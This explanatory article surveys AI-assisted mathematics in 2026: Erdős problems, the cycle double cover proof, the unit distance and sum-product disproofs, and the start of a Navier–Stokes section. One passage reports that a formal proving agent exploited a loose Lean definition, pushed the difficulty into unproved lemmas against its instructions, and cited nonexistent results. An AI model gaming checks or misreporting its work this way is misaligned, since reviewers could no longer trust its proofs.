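The team's experts judged that none of the new solutions would make a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of a graduate student exercise. The best was for problem 1051, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980. The problem is whether the sum of all the fractions $1/(a_n a_{n+1})$ must be irrational if the whole numbers $a_1, a_2, \dots$ grow fast enough. Aletheia proved that it must, using the classical technique of discarding the first terms and studying the rest of the series. Mathematicians then worked with Aletheia and Deep Think to generalise the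 result into a paper.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, points out that the 13 include both proofs and solutions found in the literature, and that nobody had established that all 700 problems were open. The figure of 13 out of 700 is therefore not a success rate. Feng and colleagues conclude that the 13 had stayed on the list through obscurity rather than difficulty.

### Problem 728

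By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had another candidate. Problem 728 is about how large k = a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·k!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Without some restriction on a and b there are easy examples with huge k, and the website did not make clear which restriction Erdős had intended. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an argument for one version, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof. Users of the site decided that this was only a partial result and agreed on the right version. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be strengthened to cover that version, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a Lean proof of the full statement.

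Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics with ChatGPT's help. The proof finds infinitely many examples in which k is about as large as any chosen multiple of log n. Setting n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k reduces the problem to showing that

$$\binom{m+k}{k} \ \text{ divides } \ \binom{2m}{m}.$$

One can check this separately for each prime p. Ernst Kummer proved that the exponent of p in the right-hand number is the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For example, $\binom{6}{3} = 20 = 2^2 \cdot 5$, and adding 3 to itself in binary takes two carries. A typical large m has many base-p digits that are at least p/2, and each of them forces a carry, so the right-hand number is divisible by a high power of p. The left-hand number is divisible by only a low power of p unless one of m+1, …, m+k is divisible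 by an unusually high power. Counting then shows that the numbers from M to 2M that fail for some prime are too few to fill the range, so some m in it works for every prime.

Nobody has found an earlier solution, and Sothanaphan describes 728 as the first Erdős problem that people agree an AI system resolved autonomously. The method was familiar, since Carl Pomerance had used carries and random-looking digits in 2015 to study divisors of the same numbers $\binom{2m}{m}$. When users of the site told him about the new proof, he replied that his argument could be adapted to give a similar result, with a lemma identical to one in the AI's proof. His version was slightly stronger. By the definitions used here, the AI's proof is an extension of known methods. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the problem open but minor.

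### A formal agent on 353 problems

Experts need a lot of time to check hundreds of proofs written in prose. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) had their agent write its proofs directly in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They ran it on the 353 Erdős problems that volunteers had already stated in Lean.

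The simplest version of the AlphaProof Nexus agent runs copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro separately. Each copy starts from a file with the theorem and the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof. The model edits the file, Lean reports errors, and the model tries again. If the placeholder is still there when the session ends, the model adds notes to the file on what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file.

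The full version adds AlphaProof, which tries to fill in small gaps, and a shared store of unfinished proofs that other copies can build on. Cheaper models compare these proofs in pairs and judge which is more plausible, clearer and more novel, and the results become ratings like those of chess players. The ratings serve as a score for half-finished proofs, which FunSearch lacked.

The full agent settled 9 of the 353 problems for a few hundred dollars of computing each, not counting runs on the problems it failed to solve. The nine come from seven entries in Bloom's list, and two are variants of the listed question. The oldest dates from 1970. Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran the simplest agent on the same nine, and it solved them all but cost more on the harder ones. The full agent's extra components therefore saved money, but this test can't show whether they would matter on problems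 harder than these nine.

Problem 125 gives an idea of the difficulty. Let A be the numbers whose digits in base 3 are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers with the same property in base 4. The question is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N is. The agent proved that they do not. If N is close to both a power of 3 and a power of 4, the members of A below N reach only about N/2 and those of B only about N/3, so no sum falls between about 5N/6 and N. The proof repeatedly uses such coincidences between powers to lower the share of numbers that are sums.

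In its first attempt at this problem, the agent exploited an overly strict interpretation of "density" in the Lean statement. Experts corrected the statement, and the agent solved the new version too. In a sample of its failures, it often moved the whole difficulty into a helper lemma that restated the problem and left it unproved, even when its instructions forbade this. It also relied on nonexistent results that it attributed to the literature. Lean rejected these attempts because of the missing proofs, but a tired human reader might have accepted them.

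The agent did better on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, proving 44 of 492. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), Gemini went through 2,649 open conjectures and picked 500 that seemed interesting, not famous and suitable for automatic proof, and eight then dropped out for technical reasons. Most of the remaining 492 had probably received little attention. Because the selection favoured the agent, the difference between 9% here and under 3% on the Erdős problems is weak evidence about either field.

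### Problem 1196

Most of these results are minor, but problem 1196 drew the attention of specialists. A set of whole numbers above 1 is primitive if none of them divides another, as in {2, 5, 9, 21} or the set of all primes. Since Erdős's work in the 1930s, mathematicians have measured such a set by the sum

$$f(A) = \sum_{a \in A} \frac{1}{a \log a}.$$

In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of A is larger than x, then f(A) is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to zero as x grows. The limit 1 cannot be lowered, because f(A) gets arbitrarily close to 1 for sets of numbers with exactly k prime factors. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had proved the best known bound, about 1.399.

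All the arguments use the fact that if one starts with a number and keeps dividing, each number in the chain divides the one before, so a primitive set contains at most one of them. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, explain that the earlier literature had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, which takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. This alone gives the bound 1.78, which Lichtman and others had lowered with further arguments. Any improvement has to use more information about primitive sets, because 1.78 is the exact limit for a wider class of sets, which only have to avoid divisions of this kind.

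Price, who has no degree in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro. Its proof amounts to dividing at random. The number n goes to n/q with probability

$$\frac{\Lambda(q)}{\log n},$$

where Λ(q), the von Mangoldt function, equals log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. From 12, for instance, one divides by 3 with probability 44%, and by 2 or by 4 with probability 28% each. The probabilities add up to 1 because the values of Λ over all divisors of n add up to log n, a textbook identity.

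It helps to think of probability as a fluid that runs down from larger numbers to their divisors. One can pour it in at numbers above x in such a way that exactly 1/(n log n) runs through each n in the range. No drop can pass through two members of A, so f(A) is at most the total amount of fluid. All of it eventually falls below x, and the amount that does so is

$$\sum_{n<x} \frac1n \sum_{q \ge x/n} \frac{\Lambda(q)}{q \log^2 (nq)} \;\approx\; \sum_{n<x} \frac{1}{n \log x} \;\approx\; 1.$$

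The first approximation uses a nineteenth-century estimate about primes, and the second uses the fact that the fractions 1/n for n below x add up to about log x.

In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) reports that people who had worked on the problem began by translating it into probability theory, while the model worked directly with whole numbers. Tao noticed that the model's solution nevertheless contained an implicit link between whole numbers and probability. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that nobody had tried because of "human aesthetics and convention".

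Barreto used software from the company Math Inc. to check the proof in Lean, which took roughly 4,000 lines, according to *LeanMarathon* (2026). Tao conjectured that some weighting of the numbers would flow down the chain without loss. George Lowther proved that one exists, and Will Sawin and Barreto independently found a formula for it. The paper, whose eight authors include Price, Lichtman, Tao and Barreto, rewrote the proof and applied the method to other problems. The method yields problem 1217, a revised form of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin, and a shorter proof of a theorem on primitive sets for which Lichtman was already known. Models also helped with each of these. A model proved 1217 in an autonomous run. For the shorter proof, people supplied the version of the chain and suggested two key lemmas.

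Every part of the proof had already been published, and the idea of using random chains to bound such sets goes back at least to the 1960s in combinatorics. The proof therefore extends known methods, but it differs from the solution to 728. Alexeev and colleagues believe that mathematicians had overlooked this combination of methods since Erdős's 1935 paper, and other people are already using it. Przemek Chojecki used similar methods with GPT-5.4 to answer problem 858, and Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky observed that the results carry over to polynomials and permutations. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, called this one "reasonably interesting".

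### The cycle double cover conjecture

In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which many people had tried to prove, unlike most of the problems on Bloom's list. The conjecture is about graphs. A graph consists of dots and the lines, called edges, that join them. A cycle is a closed loop that visits no dot twice, and a cycle double cover is a list of cycles in which every edge appears exactly twice. For example, four dots with all six possible edges form the skeleton of a tetrahedron. The boundaries of its four triangular faces are a cycle double cover, because each edge borders two faces.

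A bridge is an edge whose removal would split the graph. It lies on no cycle, so a graph with a bridge has no cycle double cover. In the 1970s several mathematicians, including George Szekeres and Paul Seymour, independently conjectured that every graph without a bridge has one. If such a graph can be drawn on paper without crossings, the borders of its regions essentially form a cycle double cover, so the difficulty lies in the graphs that can't be drawn this way.

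*A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (Oum, 2026) presents the argument below in a form that advanced undergraduates could follow.

1. It is enough to treat graphs in which three edges meet at every dot and which stay connected when one removes any two edges. Specialists had long known this.
2. Each edge of such a graph gets a label, a string of three bits other than 000, so that the three labels at every dot add up to 000. Bits add separately, with 1 + 1 = 0. François Jaeger and Peter Kilpatrick independently proved in the 1970s that such labels always exist.
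3. At a dot whose edges have labels a, b and c, one picks any string t. The edge labelled a receives the pair t+b and t+c, the edge labelled b receives t+a and t+c, and the edge labelled c receives t+a and t+b. Each string then appears on exactly two of the three edges, or on none. For any one of the eight possible strings, the edges that carry it therefore form closed loops. Since each edge carries two strings, these loops cover it twice.
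4. Every edge receives a pair from each of its two ends, and the two pairs must agree. This condition gives a system of linear equations for the strings t, with three unknown bits for each dot and two equations for each edge. There are exactly as many equations as unknowns, so a solution is not guaranteed.
5. A system of this kind has no solution only if some combination of its equations reduces to 0 = 1. Whenever the left-hand sides cancel, each dot contributes 1 to the right-hand side if an odd number of its edges take part in the combination, and 0 otherwise. Every edge has two ends, so the total is always even, and the combination reduces to 0 = 0.

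On the tetrahedron's skeleton, one can label the three pairs of opposite edges 001, 010 and 011 and take t = 000 everywhere. Each edge then receives the other two labels as its strings, so the edges labelled 001 receive 010 and 011. The four edges that carry the string 001 form a loop through all four dots. The strings 010 and 011 each give another such loop, and together the three loops cover every edge twice.

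Because there are eight strings, the proof needs at most eight families of loops. Whether five are always enough remains open. *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (2026) restates the proof in more combinatorial terms and shows that step 4 has a solution for every choice of labels in step 2, not just for a well-chosen one.

### Why people had missed so short a proof

The reduction and the labels had been available for decades, and the remaining steps use linear algebra that students learn in their first years. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports that the proof needed few new ideas and mostly combined methods people had already tried. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, said that the conjecture had received considerable attention and that the proof was surprisingly short.

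Sutherland's explanation is that once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts and students may spend less time on it, so the reputation sustains itself. He expects more cases of supposedly hard problems with easy solutions. This is a guess, and the number of prominent mathematicians who did work on the conjecture and proved special cases is some evidence against it. Another possible reason is that a system with as many equations as unknowns does not obviously always have a solution, so someone who met this one might well have expected it to fail for some labels and looked for better ones. The problem had seemed to need a conceptual breakthrough, but an extension of known methods was enough.

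### Prompts, persistence and checking

People contributed less mathematics to these results than GPY contributed to Zhang's, but they had to get the models to attempt the problems. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told a problem was unsolved. They learned to write prompts that hid a problem's difficulty, which Barreto described as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is".

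OpenAI's published prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents, not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up". Sutherland described most of the prompt as scaffolding to make the model put in enough effort. Nobody has published a comparison with a plain prompt on the same problem, so it is unclear how much each instruction mattered.

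Price also checks a model's solution by giving it to a fresh copy of the chatbot, asking it to find errors, and repeating this until the proof seems to hold up. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to judge the result, so he and Barreto look for mathematicians willing to read it. Large companies rely on experts too. Aarhus University says its mathematician Gergely Bérczi identified suitable problems for AlphaProof Nexus, validated its solutions and helped write them up in ordinary language.

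Bloom was surprised that, until May 2026, most of the new results on his list came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models rather than from the companies' own teams. He also sees many more papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI system has written and checked and no human has read. *From Solvers to Research* reports roughly 60 AI contributions to Erdős problems that involved no significant human help and had no known counterpart in the literature. About 60 more also needed little human help but did have a counterpart, which in some cases was found only afterwards. The largest group, with well over 100 contributions, are collaborations in which people did a significant part of the work.

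## The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem, number 90 on Bloom's list, is to determine how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős posed this well-known problem in 1946, returned to it many times and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof of his conjectured answer. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture.

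### Counting distances in a grid

A row of n evenly spaced points has n − 1 pairs at distance 1. A square grid has more. A 5 × 5 grid has 40, of which 20 are horizontal and 20 are vertical. The grid can also be rescaled to make any distance between its points equal to 1. Points a knight's move apart (two steps in one direction and one step at right angles) are √5 apart, and the 5 × 5 grid has 48 such pairs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 puts all 48 pairs at distance 1.

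The knight's move wins because 5 = 1² + 2² allows eight directions from a point, while distance 1 allows only four. Distance √65 allows sixteen, since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Larger grids have room for distances with more and more directions. Erdős showed that a well-chosen distance occurs at least

$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

times in a grid of n points, for some constant c > 0. The extra exponent tends to 0, though very slowly: log log n is still only about 5.4 when n is $10^{100}$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In the usual form, the conjecture says that the number of unit distances is at most n to a power that tends to 1. An arrangement with $n^{1.01}$ pairs for arbitrarily large n would refute it.

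Erdős proved an upper bound of order $n^{3/2}$, using the fact that two unit circles cross in at most two points. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered it to order $n^{4/3}$, and nobody has improved that exponent since. Tao gives one reason in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on his blog What's new. If one counts pairs whose displacement lies on a parabola instead of a circle, some grids reach $n^{4/3}$, so a proof of a better bound would have to use a property that circles have and parabolas lack.

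### How larger number systems beat the grid

The counterexample starts from an algebraic reading of Erdős's grid. The point (a, b) corresponds to the Gaussian integer a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The squared length a² + b² is the product of a + bi and its conjugate a − bi. Some primes split into such a pair, for example 5 = (2+i)(2−i) and 13 = (3+2i)(3−2i). To find a point with squared length 65, one picks one factor of 5 and one factor of 13 and multiplies them:

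$$(2+i)(3+2i) = 4+7i, \qquad (2+i)(3-2i) = 8-i.$$

With t primes there are $2^t$ ways to choose. The grid must be about as wide as the distance, so if the primes are all of size about T, then n is about $T^t$. Each point therefore has about

$$2^t = n^{\log 2/\log T}$$

partners. Few primes lie below any given size, so a larger t forces a larger T, and the exponent log 2/log T sinks towards 0.

The way out is to make n larger while keeping the same primes. For this the model replaced the Gaussian integers with the integers of larger number fields. A number field consists of the fractions together with the roots of some polynomial, and its degree D is the number of coordinates that each element needs. The Gaussian case has degree 2. Adding √3 gives degree 4, with elements a + bi + c√3 + di√3. In this field 13 splits further, into the four factors (4 ± √3 ± i)/2, which form two conjugate pairs.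 Choosing one factor from each pair gives four numbers of length √13:

$$3+2i, \quad 3-2i, \quad \tfrac12(7+i\sqrt3), \quad \tfrac12(7-i\sqrt3).$$

The Gaussian integers had only the first two. But the new field needs a larger set of points. Each of its elements has two values in the complex plane, because √3 can be swapped for −√3, and we have to collect the elements for which both values are small. That takes about 13² points instead of 13. The number of partners is also squared, from 2 to 4, so the exponent stays the same.

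The heuristic in What's new gives about $T^{Dt/2}$ points in degree D, with $2^{Dt/2}$ partners each. The number of partners is therefore the number of points raised to the power log 2/log T, which does not depend on D. Erdős kept D fixed and used more and more primes, whereas OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and let D go to infinity, so that T does not grow and the exponent does not shrink.

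Bloom (2026), in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, compares this to an old trick for a simpler problem. The set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} has 26 different sums of two members but only 25 different differences. The lists of d numbers from this set, added and subtracted place by place, have $26^d$ sums and $25^d$ differences. So there are arbitrarily large sets where the number of sums is the number of differences raised to the power log 26/log 25 ≈ 1.012. The points in the unit distance problem must lie in the plane, but an element of a number field behaves like a list of its D/2 complex values, and the first value alone identifies it. One can therefore build the set in many dimensions and plot only the first value of each element.

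### The proof, step by step

The heuristic ignores several losses, and most of the proof shows that they are small enough for the argument to still work. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Take a field that consists of a totally real field (one whose elements have only real values) with i added. In such a field, a number with length 1 in one of its complex values has length 1 in all of them. Choose t primes that split completely in the field, into conjugate pairs of factors.
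2. Pick one factor from each pair in all $2^{Dt/2}$ ways. In large fields the factors may not be actual numbers. They may exist only as ideals, which are sets of numbers that stand in for a missing factor. Ideals fall into finitely many classes, and two ideals in the same class differ by multiplication by an actual number. If there are h classes, at least $2^{Dt/2}/h$ of the products share one. Comparing these with one another gives that many actual numbers, and dividing each by its conjugate gives a number of length exactly 1.
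3. These numbers are fractions whose denominators involve only the chosen primes. Collect all the elements with the same denominator whose values all lie in a disc of fixed radius, and plot the first value of each. Adding one of the numbers from step 2 shifts every value by exactly 1, so a point that is not too close to the edge lands on another point of the set, one unit away.
4. Compare the gain with the losses. The number of classes and the points near the edge cost at most a factor $C^D$ for some constant C, as long as the field's discriminant also grows no faster than that. (The discriminant measures how thinly the field's integers are spread.) With enough primes the gain is larger. The whole set has at most a constant to the power D points, so a surplus that grows exponentially in D is a fixed power of n.

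The argument still needs infinitely many fields with growing degree, a modest discriminant and the same primes splitting in all of them. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich supplied the tool in 1964. They studied towers of fields, each containing the one before, through the group of symmetries of the whole tower. If the group has d generators and at most d²/4 relations between them, it is infinite and the tower never stops. Forcing a prime to split adds one relation. Alon and colleagues give an example in which only 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 may divide the discriminants of the real fields, and 101 must split. The group then has five generators and at most six relations, just below the limit of 25/4, so the tower never stops.

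The model's own version was more delicate. It used each of many splitting primes once. This required showing that the number of these primes could grow about as fast as the square of the number of primes in the discriminant. After reading it, Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton University, saw that a single splitting prime is enough if one uses high powers of its factors.

### From an unspecified exponent to 1.014

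The original proof shows that the exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount but does not say how much. The simplified proof gives an excess of about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, which refutes the conjecture but hardly suggests the true answer. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, obtained

$$n^{1.014}$$

pairs for arbitrarily large n. He tightened nearly every step. The largest change was to allow primes that split only partly. Small primes rarely split completely in these towers, so the original argument had to use large ones, which made the point sets much bigger than necessary. Sawin's version uses 22 primes, from 2 to 179, and raises their factors to powers as high as 50. Nobody can draw the resulting sets: the bound on their size has about 120 digits for every degree of the field.

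Sawin also showed that this form of the argument can't give an exponent above about 1.243, even with the best imaginable fields, so it can't reach 4/3. By early July 2026, according to Tao's post, the record exponent was 1.0358. The upper bound had not changed. New interest in the problem led Senger (2026) to make public a stalled attempt from 2015–2021 in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*.

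Someone using Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found a weaker improvement on Erdős's grid that doesn't need Golod and Shafarevich's towers. It uses only the field generated by i and the square roots of many medium-sized primes, and it gives $n^{1+c/\log\log\log n}$ unit distances, so the exponent still tends to 1. Both the field's degree and the number of primes grow with n. Tao remarks that people or AI systems could easily have found this construction first, as a natural modification of the grid, and then used the towers to strengthen it. A further paper on Anthropic's site, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, refutes only the sharper form of Erdős's conjecture, in which the exponent exceeds 1 by at most a constant over log log n.

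### What people did before and after the proof

OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. They then consulted outside specialists, including Daniel Litt, who knew the towers well and soon convinced himself that the proof was correct. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one shot, and people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Nobody suggested number fields or told the model that the conjecture was false.

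*OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (南, 2026) reports that the abridged record of the model's reasoning exceeds 75,000 words. Arul Shankar, a number theorist who read it, noted that the model spent a large majority of its effort looking for a counterexample, and that it tried many ideas quickly before working methodically on the one that succeeded. At one point it reasoned that extreme arrangements could always be taken to have algebraic coordinates, perhaps of enormous degree, and that the degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples."

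Alon, Bloom, Gowers, Litt, Sawin, Shankar, Jacob Tsimerman, Victor Wang and Melanie Matchett Wood wrote the companion paper. They shortened the proof, traced its ingredients in the literature and each added a personal assessment. OpenAI had asked them to look at the result, so they were not a random sample of mathematicians, though Bloom had publicly criticised the company's earlier announcements about Erdős problems.

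### A new idea, or a route that people had neglected

Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close. Tsimerman, who announced in July that he was joining OpenAI, would have accepted it for any journal. Shankar credited current models with "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, was more restrained, saying in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

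Earlier work supports his view. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar pigeonhole argument with small splitting primes to bound parts of the class group. Hendrik Lenstra had built codes from infinite towers of fields, and others had used such towers to pack spheres. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already forced primes, even infinitely many of them, to split at every level of a tower. But nobody had let the degree of the field grow in order to place points in a plane. High-degree fields are a natural source of codes and sphere packings, which have many dimensions, but the unit distance problem has only two. By the definitions used here, the proof extends known methods. It combines methods from more distant areas than any earlier AI result on Erdős's problems, and the combination turned out to be reusable.

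One reason nobody had found a disproof is that almost everyone believed the conjecture. Erdős consistently thought it was true, and the decades in which nobody improved on his grid seemed to confirm it. Gowers had thought a little about the problem and never considered trying to disprove it. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had essentially proved a related conjecture of Erdős, on the number of different distances among n points, which would follow from the unit distance conjecture. Gowers took this as a sign that the unit distance conjecture would be proved in time too.

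According to Bloom, finding the proof required one good mathematician to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth the effort, and know enough about towers of fields to see that existing theory would complete the proof. Few people in discrete geometry know that theory, and several of the number theorists who do had barely heard of the problem. Wood thinks the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had set out to do so a month earlier and spent as much time on it as they spent reading the model's proof, but no one had a reason to bring them together.

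This is plausible but untestable, and the mistaken consensus can't be the whole explanation, because at least one person with the right background did look for a counterexample. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, Tsimerman briefly tried to build one from number fields of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails, with too many choices to make about the size of the primes, the size of the region and the amount of splitting. He warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

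Sawin adds a mathematical reason for giving up. The natural first step is to replace the Gaussian integers with the integers of some other fixed field and then enlarge the set of points. This gives Erdős's bound again, whichever field one picks, because the primes still have to grow when D is fixed, as in the heuristic above. Someone who did this calculation would see no sign that the choice of field matters, and so would have no reason to try a sequence of fields. The improvement appears only when one fixes the size of the region and changes the field.

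Gowers tries to measure the proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which is formally a single bit of information but is more helpful than that when everybody believes the conjecture. The second would be to generalise the standard construction. Sawin suggested a third, which is to try fields of increasing degree but with primes of bounded size. Gowers thinks the whole list is fairly short, and he suspects that the proof by Guth and Katz would need a much longer one. He admits that he is speculating, and he expects AI systems soon to solve problems whose difficulty nobody can play down in this way.

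He had first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be superfluous. He was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, because he had expected a proof to need a major new idea. Bloom also became a little less enthusiastic when he learned this. He thinks the result shows that number theory is far more relevant to such questions than people suspected, but provides none of the new geometric tools that a proof would probably have required.

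Sawin worked out the natural analogues of the approach for the distinct distances problem and for unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles. In the planar unit distance problem, each splitting prime ideal doubles the number of choices. In the other two problems, a prime ideal of size N contributes a factor of only about 1 + 1/N, which is far too small to offset the discriminant.

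Wood also objects that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier ideas. A human author who left them out would be presumed not to know them, but a language model has in some sense read them all.

### The sum-product conjecture for real numbers

Within days the same idea led to a disproof of another conjecture. For a finite set A of numbers, let A + A be the set of all sums of two members and AA the set of all products. Evenly spaced numbers have few sums, and numbers in a constant ratio have few products. For example, {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. Erdős published the sum-product conjecture, also named after Szemerédi, in 1976. It is the claim that no large set has few of both. More precisely, the larger of the two counts should be at least |A|, the size of A, raised to a power that tends to 2 as |A| grows. The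 best proved exponent for real numbers is a little above 4/3.

Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed arbitrarily large sets $A$ of real numbers with at most $|A|^{2-c}$ distinct sums and at most $|A|^{2-c}$ distinct products, for a fixed $c > 0$. They started from an example by Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley, who multiplied every number in an interval by every member of a short geometric progression. That set has fewer sums and products than expected, but the reduction is only logarithmic because the terms of the progression spread out exponentially fast.

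In a number field of high degree, units can take the place of the progression. A unit is an integer of the field whose reciprocal is also an integer of the field, as with 2 + √3 and 2 − √3, whose product is 1. Bloom and colleagues took a totally real field of degree d, a set G of units of moderate size and a box P of the field's integers, and let A be the set of all products of a member of G and a member of P. They arranged that different choices give different products, so |A| = |G||P|. Products of two units in G are again units of moderate size, and there are at most $C^d|G|$ of them. It follows that

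$$|AA| \le C^d\,|G|\,|P|^2 = \frac{C^d}{|G|}\,|A|^2 .$$

The units are dense enough that |G| can exceed $(2C)^d$, so there are at most $2^{-d}|A|^2$ products. There are also not many sums, because they all lie in a box only a constant factor wider in each of the d directions. Since |A| is about a constant to the power d, the factor $2^{-d}$ is a fixed power of |A|. The saving is tiny, with c around 0.00000087 in a rough calculation.

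Bloom and colleagues say that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to revisit this possibility. The proof and its main ideas came almost entirely from people, though GPT-5.5 Pro served as a sounding board early on and suggested a short lemma that replaced a harder published result. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) argued, much as others had about unit distances, that the ideas existed but the right combination was hard to find and algebraic number theory was not a standard tool in the area. The conjecture for whole numbers, which interested Erdős most, remains open. The method doesn't reach it because the degree of the fields has to grow with the set, and whole numbers have degree 1. In June, *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026) extended the method to related expressions, such as AA + A.

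AI systems then proved the real-number result again. Levent Alpöge announced that an agent based on Claude Mythos had done so autonomously, and the paper on Anthropic's site, *A counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n^{2−ε} sum–product bound over ℝ*, gives an explicit saving of $10^{-5}$ in the exponent. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (Huang, 2026) reports a more informative test. GPT-5.5 Pro predates the human proof, and Huang switched off web search, so the model could not have seen a published solution. Huang used three prompts, which requested a plan, a full proof and a critical review. The model succeeded in seven of eight trials, and in the eighth it identified the gap in its own argument.

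Five of the seven proofs used units, with several different ways of keeping the products distinct. The other two needed no units at all. They took every integer of the field whose values $y_1, \dots, y_d$ satisfy

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} |y_j|^p \le T^p d$$

for a small exponent p. Adding or multiplying two such numbers gives a number in another region of the same type, which limits the sums and the products at once. These proofs use less number theory than any of the public ones.

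Huang's prompts stated the theorem and said that mathematicians had recently proved and accepted it, so the model started with Gowers's first hint. Huang notes that asking for a proof and a disproof in separate runs would avoid the need for this hint, at about twice the cost, but did not test this. The seven successes show how readily a public model could find the counterexample when told that the conjecture was false, but we can't estimate from them how often the same model would have found it while the answer was unknown.

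## Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

The Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills problems are among the most famous in mathematics, and specialists had spent decades working out strategies for both, whereas few people had ever looked for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute included them among its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each solution. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and in October the company announced a proof of the first half of the Yang–Mills problem.

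### What blow-up means

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density with velocity u and pressure p, they read

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves. The right side combines friction inside the fluid (with strength set by the viscosity ν), differences in pressure, and an outside force f, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation keeps the fluid from piling up anywhere.

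The difficulty comes from the term (u·∇)u, in which the velocity acts on itself. The simplest equation with this kind of feedback is y′ = y². If y starts at 1, the solution is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. A fluid flow blows up, or develops a singularity, if it starts smooth and its speed grows without bound in a finite time. Viscosity counteracts this growth by evening out differences in velocity. A real fluid can't blow up because it consists of molecules, so a singularity would mark the point where the equations stop describing the fluid.

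In two dimensions mathematicians proved long ago that blow-up can't happen. In three dimensions a spinning column of fluid can stretch, which makes it thinner and makes it spin faster, and conservation of energy doesn't obviously stop this. If u(x, t) is a flow without outside force, then so is

$$\lambda\,u(\lambda x, \lambda^2 t),$$

which is the same motion at 1/λ of the size and λ times the speed. Its kinetic energy is smaller by a factor of λ. Small and violent motions are therefore cheap, and a limited supply of energy could in principle pay for smaller and faster ones without end. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist in a generalised sense that allows for singularities, but he could not tell whether singularities ever occur.

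### What the Clay problem asks

Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official version of the Navier–Stokes problem as four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. Smithsonian Magazine describes it more simply, as the yes-or-no question of whether the solutions are always smooth.

- A: without an outside force, every flow in unbounded space that starts smoothly (and dies away quickly at large distances) stays smooth forever.
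- B: the same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- C: in unbounded space, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts forever.
- D: the same holds for periodic flows.

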